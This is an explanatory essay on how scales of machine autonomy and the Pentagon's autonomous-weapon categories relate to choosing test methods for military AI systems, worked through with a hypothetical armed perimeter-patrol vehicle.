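# Levels of autonomy and the choice of test methods for military AI systems

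## What is a level of autonomy, and what does a military test have to find out?

A level of autonomy is a category or rank for how much a system does or decides without a person. Defence ministries, engineers and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) use levels to describe systems ranging from guided missiles to supply robots. Some also use them to plan tests, because they think a machine that acts alone needs different checks from one that waits for an order. Judging that idea requires distinguishing between automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence, which people often treat as the same thing.

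Automation means that a machine does work a person would otherwise do. An autoloader that lifts shells into a tank gun, for example, only takes over one crew member's job. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a handbook for the US government's own test teams, defines autonomy as delegating a task to a machine that can then operate without external control. Artificial intelligence (AI), the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally take human intelligence, is a way to achieve autonomy. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following a programmer's rules, is one kind of AI. The guidebook's definition of AI also covers elaborate rule-based programs.

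Automation, AI and autonomy can each occur without the others, or nearly so. The autoloader is automation with no AI and no discretion. Software that offers an analyst a second opinion on a satellite photograph uses AI, but the analyst still studies every picture and nothing happens until she acts. An old-fashioned sea mine is an example of autonomy without AI. Once armed, it explodes when a ship's magnetic field trips the fuze, with nobody watching, and few engineers would call the fuze AI. The Department of Defense might well call the mine automatic rather than autonomous, since its guidebook leaves out automatic systems without complex rules. Autonomy without any automation is hard to find, because a machine that makes decisions is already doing part of the work. The nearest example would be a dispatch program that commits convoys to roads on its own while soldiers do all the driving.

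Official definitions of autonomy differ slightly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines an autonomous system as one with the authority to make decisions without human intervention. The guidebook's definition is about delegating a task. A robot that follows a fixed track around a warehouse easily fits the guidebook's definition, but it fits the manual's only if staying on the track counts as a decision. It therefore helps to distinguish task automation, in which the machine does the work, from decision authority, which is the right to commit the system to an action. Either a person holds that authority or someone has delegated it to the machine.

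### A patrol vehicle with four functions

A hypothetical uncrewed vehicle patrols the perimeter of a military base. It has four functions, or jobs within the system. It navigates by choosing a route, steering and avoiding obstacles, while a supervisor in a control room watches and can halt it. It detects objects with a machine-learning model that marks people, vehicles and animals in the camera images. It proposes targets by selecting the detections that look hostile and sending each to an operator with a picture and a location. It fires a mounted gun only after the operator approves that particular target.

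Target proposal shows why the two terms need separating. The software does nearly all the work of searching for, comparing and selecting candidate targets, but it is not authorized to commit the vehicle to firing. In navigation, the machine does the work and is also authorized to act, unless the supervisor stops it.

Three common arrangements describe where the person stands:

- **Human in the loop:** the machine recommends and a person must approve before it acts. The gun works this way.
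- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts while a person monitors and can intervene. The vehicle's driving works this way.
- **Human out of the loop:** the machine acts without human oversight or intervention. Object detection comes close, since nobody reviews the images in which the model found nothing. An intruder whom the detector misses never reaches the operator's screen.

The Department of Defense uses "human in the loop" more broadly in its glossary, where the term also covers the pilot of a remotely controlled vehicle, although a pilot who steers by hand is not approving a recommendation. The narrower sense is more useful for the patrol vehicle because it singles out the moment of approval. The Department also notes in the guidebook that one system may move between all three arrangements during a mission, and that testers must therefore examine the handovers, including cases where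 the system expects a person to step in and no one does.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems classifies weapons by how they select and engage targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can do both without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The patrol vehicle is semi-autonomous if approving a target that the software picked out counts as selecting it. How well the vehicle drives does not affect the classification.

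### What the two kinds of testing are for

Developmental testing is meant to find faults and check the design against its requirements while engineers are still building the system. Testers might check whether the patrol vehicle stops within the specified distance, or whether its gun stays locked when the radio link drops. The contractor does some of this work, and government teams do some independently. Testing should begin while officials are still writing the requirements, because testers can't measure a requirement such as "navigates safely". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing for selected programmes. That office sponsored its first workshop on autonomy in 2015, according to the *Autonomous Systems* page of the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses).

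Operational testing instead checks whether the finished system is fit for its missions when its intended users operate it. US law, as published on the government site govinfo, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". Roughly, equipment is effective if it does its job, and suitable if troops can keep it working and cope with the demands of using it. A patrol vehicle could meet its full specification and still fail because a guard company on its fourth night shift could not keep up with the alerts.

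Different organisations are also responsible for the two kinds of testing. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), each military service's operational test agency plans and runs the operational tests, using trained operators and equipment that represents what troops will receive. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the President appoints, monitors the programmes on an oversight list and reports on them independently. To keep a company from grading its own product, the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees on major programmes from helping to conduct the operational test, except to the extent that the military plans to have them operate, maintain or support the system in combat.

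In practice, the Pentagon wants developmental and operational testing to overlap. In its guidance on human-systems integration, the Department of Defense (2023) calls for developmental tests in which actual operators run whole missions in a controlled setting, to gather data on the interface and reduce the risk in the operational test. Part of the argument is that a confusing approval screen costs less to redesign while it is still a prototype than after the factory has delivered two hundred control stations.

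### What each test method can find

A test method is a way of getting evidence about a system. Most of what military testers do falls into six families of methods, and each would be useful for testing the patrol vehicle.

Component tests on data are the most contained. Testers take the object detector out of the vehicle, feed it images whose contents they already know, and count its mistakes. Suppose the images contain 100 people, and the detector marks 90 of them but also marks 30 bushes and fence posts as people. Its recall, the share of real people it found, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its marks that were right, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. A single accuracy figure can hide low recall, which means missed intruders, or low precision, which means false alarms.

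The choice of test images matters as much as the arithmetic. The Department of Defense's manual requires an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and that testers keep from the developers. Otherwise a team could tune its model, deliberately or not, to the examples used to test it. The test set should also include unfamiliar conditions, since a detector trained only on images of dry ground may do badly in snow. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A more basic limit is that a good score for the detector doesn't show that the whole vehicle performs well. The Department of Defense draws a comparison with an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a subsystem and then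 again in flight.

Simulation runs the vehicle's software in an artificial world, where it can drive thousands of patrols without physical wear. Testers can automatically vary the light, rain, terrain and sensor noise, and search for points where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour, such as the angle of sun at which the vehicle stops detecting a ditch. Simulation is therefore good at finding rare combinations of conditions and at mapping the edges of the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which designers intend the system to work. But it can only expose faults that its model of the world allows for, so a vehicle that would get stuck in real mud may pass the test if the simulated mud is too firm.

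Mixed trials join real and simulated parts. The Pentagon calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real equipment in real places, virtual means simulated equipment that real people often operate, and constructive means forces that exist only in software. The real patrol vehicle might drive around a test range while a computer inserts intruders into its camera feed and a real operator decides whether to approve a shot. Nobody is in danger, and the testers can cut the radio link at the worst moment as often as they like. Test teams usually begin with mostly constructive elements and bring in real ones as the system matures. Mixed trials start to reveal faults in timing and handover that a test of the detector alone could never reveal. However, connecting the parts takes specialists, and the simulated parts still have to be faithful.

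User trials examine whether the operator can tell from the screen why the software proposed this person and not the one beside him, and whether she notices the vehicle behaving oddly soon enough to act. Testers measure workload, response time and situational awareness, and check that everyone knows who is responsible for what at each handover. Such trials could reveal that operators press an approval button out of habit, a serious fault in a vehicle whose main safeguard is that button. But people in a trial may not behave as they would under fire. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that assumptions about predictable human responses may fail in stressful conditions.

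In adversarial tests, testers play an opponent who tries to make the system fail. One team might drape intruders in patterned cloth to fool the detector, another might jam the vehicle's positioning signal, and a third might try to corrupt the data from which the model learns. Ordinary trials tend to miss these weaknesses because no one is deliberately looking for them. But adversarial testers have to guess what an enemy would try, so the value of the results depends on how well they guess.

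Live exercises put the whole system in the field with troops, dust, delays and broken axles, so they can reveal how faults in different functions combine. They are poor at finding rare faults. If a steering fault occurs at random, on average once in 1,000 hours of driving, there is about a 90% chance that it will not appear in a 100-hour exercise, and the testers would not learn that the vehicle is dangerous. The Department acknowledges that complete testing before fielding is often impossible for autonomous systems, in part because many of the worst failures are so infrequent, and it recommends that testing continue after troops have the equipment.

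Testers have to choose among the six because they cannot run them all at full length. Ranges have other customers, prototypes are few, and soldiers taking part in a trial are unavailable for other work. The Department of Defense, in its instruction on operational testing, asks planners to base the scope on a risk assessment and to leave time and money for correcting faults and checking the corrections. A poor choice can also mislead. A programme could spend its whole budget on driving trials and learn a great deal about the suspension without ever examining the approval screen.

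Planners could avoid much of this work if they could choose the right test methods from a system's level. Researchers have built numbered scales with finer steps than the three loop arrangements, and the Pentagon's guidebook already recommends different tests for each arrangement. The idea behind such guidance fails if two systems at the same level need different tests, or if a change of level doesn't change the tests in a predictable way. For example, the patrol vehicle and a desktop program that proposes artillery targets from satellite images should need the same tests if a person approves every shot in both. And if the patrol vehicle no longer needed the operator's approval but was otherwise unchanged, someone who knew only the two levels should be able to say which tests to add, drop and keep.

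## Which scales are in use, and what does each one rank?

Seven schemes recur in writing on military autonomy, and they were designed for quite different purposes. Engineers wrote one for robot arms on submersibles. A US Air Force laboratory used another to track its research on drones, and a British team devised one so that fighter pilots could delegate tasks to a computer. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) reviewed the main scales and found that nearly all of them run from no autonomy to full autonomy. They differ in what increases from one level to the next. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study from the US research organisation CNA, noted that some taxonomies concentrate on a system's decisions, while others make finer distinctions about how it acquires information and forms options.

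### Scales from human-factors research

The best-known scale came from underwater robotics. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report for the US Navy's research office. A teleoperator is a machine that a person works from a distance, in this case a submersible with mechanical arms. Sound signals travel slowly through water and carry little data, so an operator on the surface would struggle to steer every movement, and it made sense to hand some steps to a computer on the vehicle. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing a single decision, such as where to grip a broken cable:

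1. The person does the whole job up to the point of giving it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
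7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

The scale ranks the computer's part in choosing an action, and then how much the person is told about it. It has little to do with physical work, because the computer carries out the action even at level 1. The biggest shift in decision authority comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator doesn't respond, the computer waits at level 5 but acts at level 6. This is also roughly the line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's authority to act stays the same and only the reporting changes. The numbers are therefore only ranks,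 and the step from 7 to 8 can't be assumed to equal the step from 5 to 6.

Later versions changed the wording. In the 2000 version, which most people now quote, the computer offers no help at level 1 and narrows the choice to a few options at level 3. In the 1978 list, level 3 already includes a recommendation, so anyone who puts a system at "level 3 on Sheridan's scale" needs to specify which list they mean.

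In a 1999 article in the journal *Ergonomics*, Mica Endsley and David Kaber also used ten levels, but based them on four roles within a task: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Pittman describes their taxonomy as a revision of the earlier scale from the human operator's perspective. Endsley and Kaber wanted levels that would apply equally to air traffic control, manufacturing and remote control. They also wanted to compare how well people performed at each level, so they had to be able to build every level into a simulation.

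| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Machine |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Machine |
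| 7. Rigid system | Both | Machine | Person | Machine |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10. Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The machine's role in the selecting column doesn't rise steadily. At level 6 the machine picks an option, and the person can accept it or substitute another. At level 7 the person alone picks, but only from the machine's list. A commander who cares most about who makes the choice might think level 7 gives the machine less authority than level 6. The machine's share of the whole task does rise, though not at every step. If a shared role counts as one point and a fully mechanical one as two, the totals for the ten levels are 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with ties between levels 3 and 4 and between levels 6 and 7.

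*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, replaces the single number with a separate rating, from low to high, for each of four stages. The stages are much like the steps a person goes through: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. For acquiring information, a low rating might mean a machine that only points a sensor where the operator wants it, and a high rating a machine that filters out data before the operator sees any. For carrying out an action, the paper's example is the photocopier, which has gradually taken over sorting, collating and stapling from the person using it.

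Parasuraman and his co-authors described the US Army's THAAD missile defence system as having high automation for acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low automation for carrying out the action, because a person kept full control over execution. A single rating for the whole system would have to average these four ratings or pick one of them.

The model is meant for designers deciding what to automate and how far. A designer first picks a provisional level for each stage, then considers how it would affect the operator's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether she might trust the machine too readily or lose her own skills. The designer then assesses how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. If the results are poor, the designer changes the level and repeats the process. For high-risk decisions, the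 paper urges caution about high automation at the selecting stage, even where it accepts high automation for gathering and analysing information.

### Scales from defence programmes

The US Air Force Research Laboratory created the Autonomous Control Levels to show how far its work on uncrewed aircraft had progressed. The scale runs up to 10, and the Pentagon printed an early version in its roadmaps for uncrewed aircraft at the start of the 2000s. In that version, a remotely guided aircraft is at level 1. An aircraft reaches level 2 by diagnosing its own condition in real time, level 3 by adapting to failures and flight conditions, and level 4 by replanning its route on board. The higher levels are for groups of aircraft that coordinate with one another (5), replan the group's tactics (6), pursue tactical goals as a group (7), distribute control among the members (8), pursue strategic goals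 (9) and operate as fully autonomous swarms (10).

A lone aircraft therefore can't get past level 4, even if it can find its way through defended airspace without supervision. Bruce Clough, an engineer at the laboratory, set out a revised version in his 2002 paper *Metrics, Schmetrics!* He added a level 0 for remotely piloted vehicles and described each level under the headings of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a standard military account of how a pilot reacts to events. In both versions, the level depends on a mixture of how much the aircraft replans and how hard its mission is. Decision authority hardly affects the level, so an aircraft that replans its route and then waits for permission to fly it could get the same level as one that flies it without asking.

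The Pentagon's 2011 *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, which laid out plans for uncrewed vehicles over the following 25 years, has only four levels:

- **Human operated:** a person makes all the decisions, although the system may report what its sensors pick up.
- **Human delegated:** the vehicle performs particular functions by itself once a person switches them on. Automatic engine control is an example.
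- **Human supervised:** the person and the system can both start actions in response to what the sensors show, but the system only within the tasks it currently has.
- **Fully autonomous:** people set goals, and the system turns them into tasks and performs them without human interaction. A person can still step in during an emergency, possibly after a long delay.

The roadmap's levels rank how freely the machine can initiate actions. At the lowest level it initiates nothing, at the next it runs functions that a person has switched on, then it initiates actions within a task, and at the highest it chooses its own tasks. Replanning comes in mainly at the highest level. These levels fit awkwardly with the roadmap's own definitions of automatic and autonomous systems, which *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013) quotes in its survey of US government plans. An automatic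 system follows a program and may steer itself along a satellite-navigation path, but it can't define the plan. An autonomous system directs itself toward a goal. By those definitions, the engine controls at the human-delegated level are automatic, so a system can have a level of autonomy without being autonomous.

The roadmap was an early attempt at a common official vocabulary. Grabowski and Rajkowski looked at more than 100 documents from the armed services and other agencies and found only 14 that dealt specifically with autonomy. They also found that before 2011, officials mostly used the word loosely to describe the improving abilities of uncrewed vehicles. The survey quotes the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, which complained in 2012 that years of arguing over definitions had wasted time and money.

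A fast-jet pilot can have too much to do, but a computer that takes over tasks unasked may make things worse. Around 2000, researchers at Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency addressed this problem with a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), part of the Cognitive Cockpit project. PACT has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 0 the pilot commands everything. The computer gives advice when the pilot requests it at level 1 and volunteers advice at level 2. At level 3 it acts if the pilot authorises the action, and at level 4 it acts unless the pilot revokes it. At level 5 it has full authority, although the pilot can still interrupt.

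Levels 3 and 4 of PACT closely match levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale, but a PACT level is a setting for each task. The pilot agrees each task's level in advance and can change it in flight. She might put the release of decoy flares at level 5 and keep missile launch at level 0. The aircraft as a whole then has no level, only a list of tasks and their current settings. Ten tasks would allow about 60 million combinations of settings.

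### The Pentagon's categories for weapons

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons into categories, including autonomous and semi-autonomous, instead of ranking them by level of autonomy. Its definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since 2012. The 2023 revision shortened "a human operator" to "an operator" and defined an operator as a person. The autonomous category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which an operator can override to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

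A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The definition still allows it to find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as she keeps control over the decision to select. The 2012 glossary defined selecting as determining that a particular target or group is to be engaged. By that definition, the operator of the patrol vehicle selects the target when she approves, even though the software found it, so the vehicle is semi-autonomous.

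Homing weapons are harder to classify because the category can depend on how the crew uses the weapon, which can't be determined by examining the weapon alone. Ilachinski describes the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that steered toward sound, as in effect the first autonomously guided munition. The directive lets a munition that locks on after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected target comes within range of its seeker. By that rule, a submarine crew that fired a Wren at a lone destroyer would have used a semi-autonomous weapon. If the crew fired it into a crowded convoy to home on whichever ship was loudest, the case for calling it autonomous would be much stronger.

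The directive's categories also leave out mines, such as the sea mine that explodes with nobody watching, and unarmed platforms. Software that only recommends targets is a less certain case. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense about friendly-fire risks, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) listed recommendations from AI-enabled decision support systems separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The desktop program that proposes artillery targets would belong in that separate group unless officials treated it as part of the gun.

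The January 2023 text is the latest version known to have been published. Garamone (2023), in the department's news report *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, attributed the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and said it left the core of the directive unchanged. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to issue another update and ordered a review every year.

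It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, Fakti.bg's summary of Washington Post reporting on arms talks in early September, still describes the 2023 revision in the present tense. This is only weak evidence that the revision remains in force, since the reporters were writing about the talks and may not have checked. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions should be updated rather than rewritten from scratch, although he thinks nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

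Unlike the directive, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine changed in 2026. Officials approved the revision in April, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions", and envisions a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. On the 1978 scale, that would be a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or 7. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

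### What each scheme ranks

Three things rise in these schemes, in different combinations: who decides, how hard the task is, and how much the machine replans.

| Scheme | What gets the rating | Who decides | Difficulty of the task | Replanning by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (10 levels) | One decision | Yes, along with what the person learns about it | No | No |
| Endsley and Kaber (10 levels) | One task, in four roles | Partly, through the selecting role | No | No |
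| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (four ratings) | Each stage of a task | Yes, at the selecting stage only | No | No |
| Autonomous Control Levels (up to 10) | An uncrewed aircraft or a group of them | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| 2011 roadmap (4 levels) | A whole uncrewed system | Yes | No | Mainly at the top level |
| PACT (6 levels) | One of the pilot's tasks, for as long as the setting lasts | Yes | No | No |
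| Directive 3000.09 (categories) | A weapon's selection and engagement of targets | Yes, for that function only | No | No |

Even the schemes that rank who decides aren't directly interchangeable, because a 5 on the 1978 scale applies to one decision, while "human supervised" in the roadmap applies to a whole vehicle.

### The patrol vehicle on three scales

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, firing the patrol vehicle's gun is at level 5, because the software picks the target and the gun fires if the operator approves. Driving is at level 6 if the supervisor's screen shows each planned turn early enough for him to stop it, and at level 7 if the screen shows only what the vehicle has already done. The scale wasn't quite meant for object detection, but the nearest match is level 9, because the model determines which images people are told about.

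The Autonomous Control Levels were designed for aircraft, so they don't fit a ground vehicle exactly. The patrol vehicle chooses its own route and can presumably change it when a fallen tree blocks the road, which corresponds to level 4. It can't rank higher because it doesn't coordinate with other vehicles, and the gun and its approval button don't affect the ranking.

Under the directive the vehicle is a semi-autonomous weapon system, because the operator approves each target.

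A design change can also alter the result on some of the three scales but not others. If engineers remove the approval step, the gun fires at whatever the software selects, and the supervisor can only order it to stop. Firing then rises to level 6 or 7 on the 1978 scale, and the vehicle becomes an autonomous weapon system under the directive, but its Autonomous Control Level stays at 4. If the engineers then restore the approval step and link the vehicle to three others, so that the four divide the perimeter among themselves, the Autonomous Control Level rises to 5, while the other two results are the same as in the original design. A test planner who knew only the result on the 1978 scale would miss the radio communication among the four vehicles, and one who knew only the result on the Air Force scale would miss the removal of the approval step.

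### Which schemes were written with testing in mind?

Sheridan and Verplank were designing remote-controlled submersibles, and the British team was designing a cockpit. The 2011 roadmap was a plan for investment. None of the three sets of levels was written as a guide to choosing tests.

Endsley and Kaber come closer, because they made their taxonomy in order to run experiments. Their levels define who does what precisely enough for a researcher to build two versions of a task and compare them in a user trial. That helps researchers study levels in general, but it doesn't show a test team which trials a particular vehicle needs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens listed things worth measuring, such as workload and misplaced trust, but they intended the list for designers choosing a level, not for testers checking a finished system. Clough presented his version of the Air Force scale at a workshop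 on measuring the performance of intelligent systems. He wanted to measure progress in research, and a programme can move up his scale without anyone establishing that the aircraft is safe.

Pittman points to a practical difficulty with using any of these scales in a test. Existing measures depend on knowing a system's goals, its mission and what triggers its behaviour, and a system in operation may be more or less autonomous than its designers stated. He outlines a method that uses only observation: record a machine's actions as a sequence, compare it with the sequence a human would produce, and count the edits needed to turn one into the other. More edits mean a higher level. This would be useful for assessing an enemy's drones, because the tester won't have their specifications. However, observation alone can't show whether a person or the machine made the decisions. A vehicle that drove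 itself exactly like a person would need no edits, so it would be placed in the lowest band, along with a vehicle that a person was steering by radio. Pittman treats the result as a minimum level for the machine, which is fair, but a minimum of 1 on a five-level scale doesn't exclude any level.

Directive 3000.09 is the only one of the seven that links its categories to rules on testing. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, it sets test and evaluation requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The patrol vehicle would therefore need testing with or without its approval button. Removing the button would more clearly affect whether the vehicle also needs a review by senior officials, which many autonomous weapons require and semi-autonomous ones generally don't.

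## How is a level turned into a choice of tests?

A test team can use a system's level of autonomy to work out who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, and therefore whose performance to measure. This is the best reason for planning tests around levels. If an operator approves every shot, she is the last check on a badly chosen target, and the team has to find out how reliably she catches one. If nobody approves the shots, avoiding bad targets depends entirely on the software.

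Suppose that over a month of simulated patrols the patrol vehicle's software proposes 30 wrong targets, such as bushes and maintenance workers. With the approval button, an operator must approve each shot. If she rejects 27 of the 30, the gun fires at the other three. If engineers replace the button with an alarm, the gun fires unless a supervisor stops it. The vehicle might raise the alarm for 20 of the 30 mistakes, and the supervisor might stop 15 of those in time. The gun would then fire at the other 15 wrong targets, compared with all 30 if there were no supervisor.

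The software is equally poor in all three versions, but the team needs to measure different things in each. With the button, it needs to measure how often the operator rejects a bad target. With the alarm, it needs to measure how often the alarm sounds and, separately, how often the supervisor reacts in time, because even perfect reactions couldn't prevent the ten wrong shots for which no alarm sounded. With no supervisor, it needs to measure only the software's error rate.

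The person meant to catch the system's mistakes may also be unable to do so. In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense gives the example of missile defence, where an operator may have too little time to respond to an incoming missile, and may either trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it. A test team that knows the system relies on an operator to catch mistakes at least knows to check for these problems. The Department also warns that when a machine takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

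Planners usually know the intended level early, often before there is a prototype. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, officials should record before formal development whether a weapon is exempt from senior review, which requires them to settle its category first. Knowing the level early helps because a team may have to book ranges and trained operators months ahead, and engineers must design the equipment for some tests into the system. To study the approval button, for example, testers will want a record of what was on the operator's screen each time she pressed it. One person quoted by Breaking Defense, a defence news site, similarly thought the 2023 revision of the directive gave project managers "a clear understanding of what they're going to have to go through".

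Levels also give designers, testers and commanders a shared vocabulary. For example, the targeting doctrine that NDTV described shifts toward human monitoring, so a tester can tell that alarms and supervisors' reactions will need more attention. Commanders can use the categories to find out what the tests covered. The directive requires them to use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing and with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission, though operators have used them with a person making the final decision to attack. If testers examined only that arrangement, a commander would have no evidence about how the drones behave when they attack on their own.

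Not all sources use the same terms, though. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary from before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Pentagon's policy. The 2023 directive doesn't use it either. Tan roughly matches "human in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "human on the loop" with operator-supervised weapons.

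The match between level and test method fails when an operator selects a group of targets. She may select a particular formation of enemy tanks and launch a semi-autonomous weapon that chooses among them without further input from her. Testers who treated this as an ordinary human-in-the-loop system would study her screen and might neglect what the weapon does if the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives, as in an example of Tan's.

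### The guidebook's tests for each arrangement

The guidebook's mapping from levels to tests takes up three points in a passage on how people and autonomous systems work as a team. Programmes don't have to follow any of the guidebook's advice. According to the Department of War, the office responsible for the guidebook had held workshops in 2015, 2019 and 2022 and had sponsored an effort to collect good practice from government, industry and universities. The mapping therefore probably reflects what experienced testers think. The passage cites no experiment that compares teams who choose tests by level with teams who choose them some other way.

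When a human is in the loop, the Department recommends concentrating on the user interface and testing whether it communicates the system's recommendations effectively and lets people make informed decisions. For the patrol vehicle, a team could show operators a series of recorded proposals, some of them wrong, and note which ones they approve and how long they take. The team needs to count decisions on the wrong proposals separately, because if 90% of the proposals are right, an operator who approves everything without looking will score 90%. It also needs to find out what the operators understood.

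The guidebook divides situational awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. An operator might perceive a man at the fence with a long object, comprehend that he is a worker with a ladder, and project that he will climb back to his truck. A team could pause the trial and ask the operator about each step. If she sees the man but can't tell that the object is a ladder, a sharper picture might help. If she recognises the ladder and approves anyway, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in her training or in the pressure to clear a queue of alerts.

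With a human on the loop, the guidebook calls for testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. For the vehicle's driving, testers might smear mud on a camera or feed in a false position, then add the time the alert takes to the time the supervisor takes to react. If the vehicle is moving at 5 metres per second toward a ditch 40 metres away and needs 5 metres to stop, the supervisor's command must arrive within seven seconds. A three-second alert followed by a five-second reaction would take too long, although a team that tested each separately might have been satisfied with both. The Department also wants measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue, so the team should repeat the trial with a supervisor who is tired or has other vehicles to watch.

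When the human is out of the loop, the tests centre on whether the system operates reliably, makes accurate decisions without help and stays within the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants done and within what limits. Intent needs its own test because a reliable, accurate machine can still do the wrong thing. For example, an unsupervised vehicle sent to watch the eastern fence might correctly detect an intruder and drive well while following them two kilometres down the road, but it would leave the fence unguarded.

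The guidebook also suggests that systems with a human in or on the loop often need to be tested in simulated or controlled settings, while those with a human out of the loop may need more realistic and changing scenarios. This is probably because testers studying people want to show each person the same events, whereas a system operating without human help must handle whatever happens. But this can only be advice about developmental testing, because the law requires realistic field conditions in operational tests even for systems that need human approval to act.

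This covers a small part of what a test team has to decide. The guidebook describes 29 methods, including simulation, adversarial testing and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software has certain properties. Its main table for choosing among them matches methods to 15 challenges, such as safety, data and components whose workings testers can't inspect. Teaming between people and machines is one of the 15. So even the Department's guidebook uses levels mostly to refine the tests that involve people, and relies on other considerations for the rest.

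The guidebook doesn't cover every system at a given level either. It leaves out human decision aids that do not physically act, such as the desktop program that proposes artillery targets. The interface tests would probably suit both that program and the patrol vehicle, since both have a human in the loop. But the program's developers would have to look elsewhere for official advice, perhaps in the Department's separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems, and they would not need to test brakes or how the system handles ditches and mud.

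### What changes with the weapon category

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon's category mainly changes who has to approve it. Many autonomous weapons need the agreement of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. When the military need is urgent, one of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirements.

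The Department of Defense exempts weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use, along with some autonomous ones. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed platforms by intercepting sudden or massed attacks. They are also exempt if they defend uncrewed vehicles and engage only equipment. The department also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

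If engineers removed the patrol vehicle's approval button, it would therefore need both reviews even with a supervisor watching, because it fires at people. The same supervised vehicle would be exempt if it shot only at drones attacking the base in large numbers. The person's role is the same in both cases, but the requirements differ because the targets do.

The testing rules are nearly the same for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. One section of the directive covers both, whatever route a programme takes through the procurement system. Both need verification, which checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. They also need realistic developmental and operational testing, including a search for unexpected behaviour, and repeated tests against cyber attack. If the weapon uses AI, testers must check that the AI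 is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had already applied one general testing rule to both categories. The Department similarly explained on its website that all weapons need extensive testing and that the directive adds a review by senior officials.

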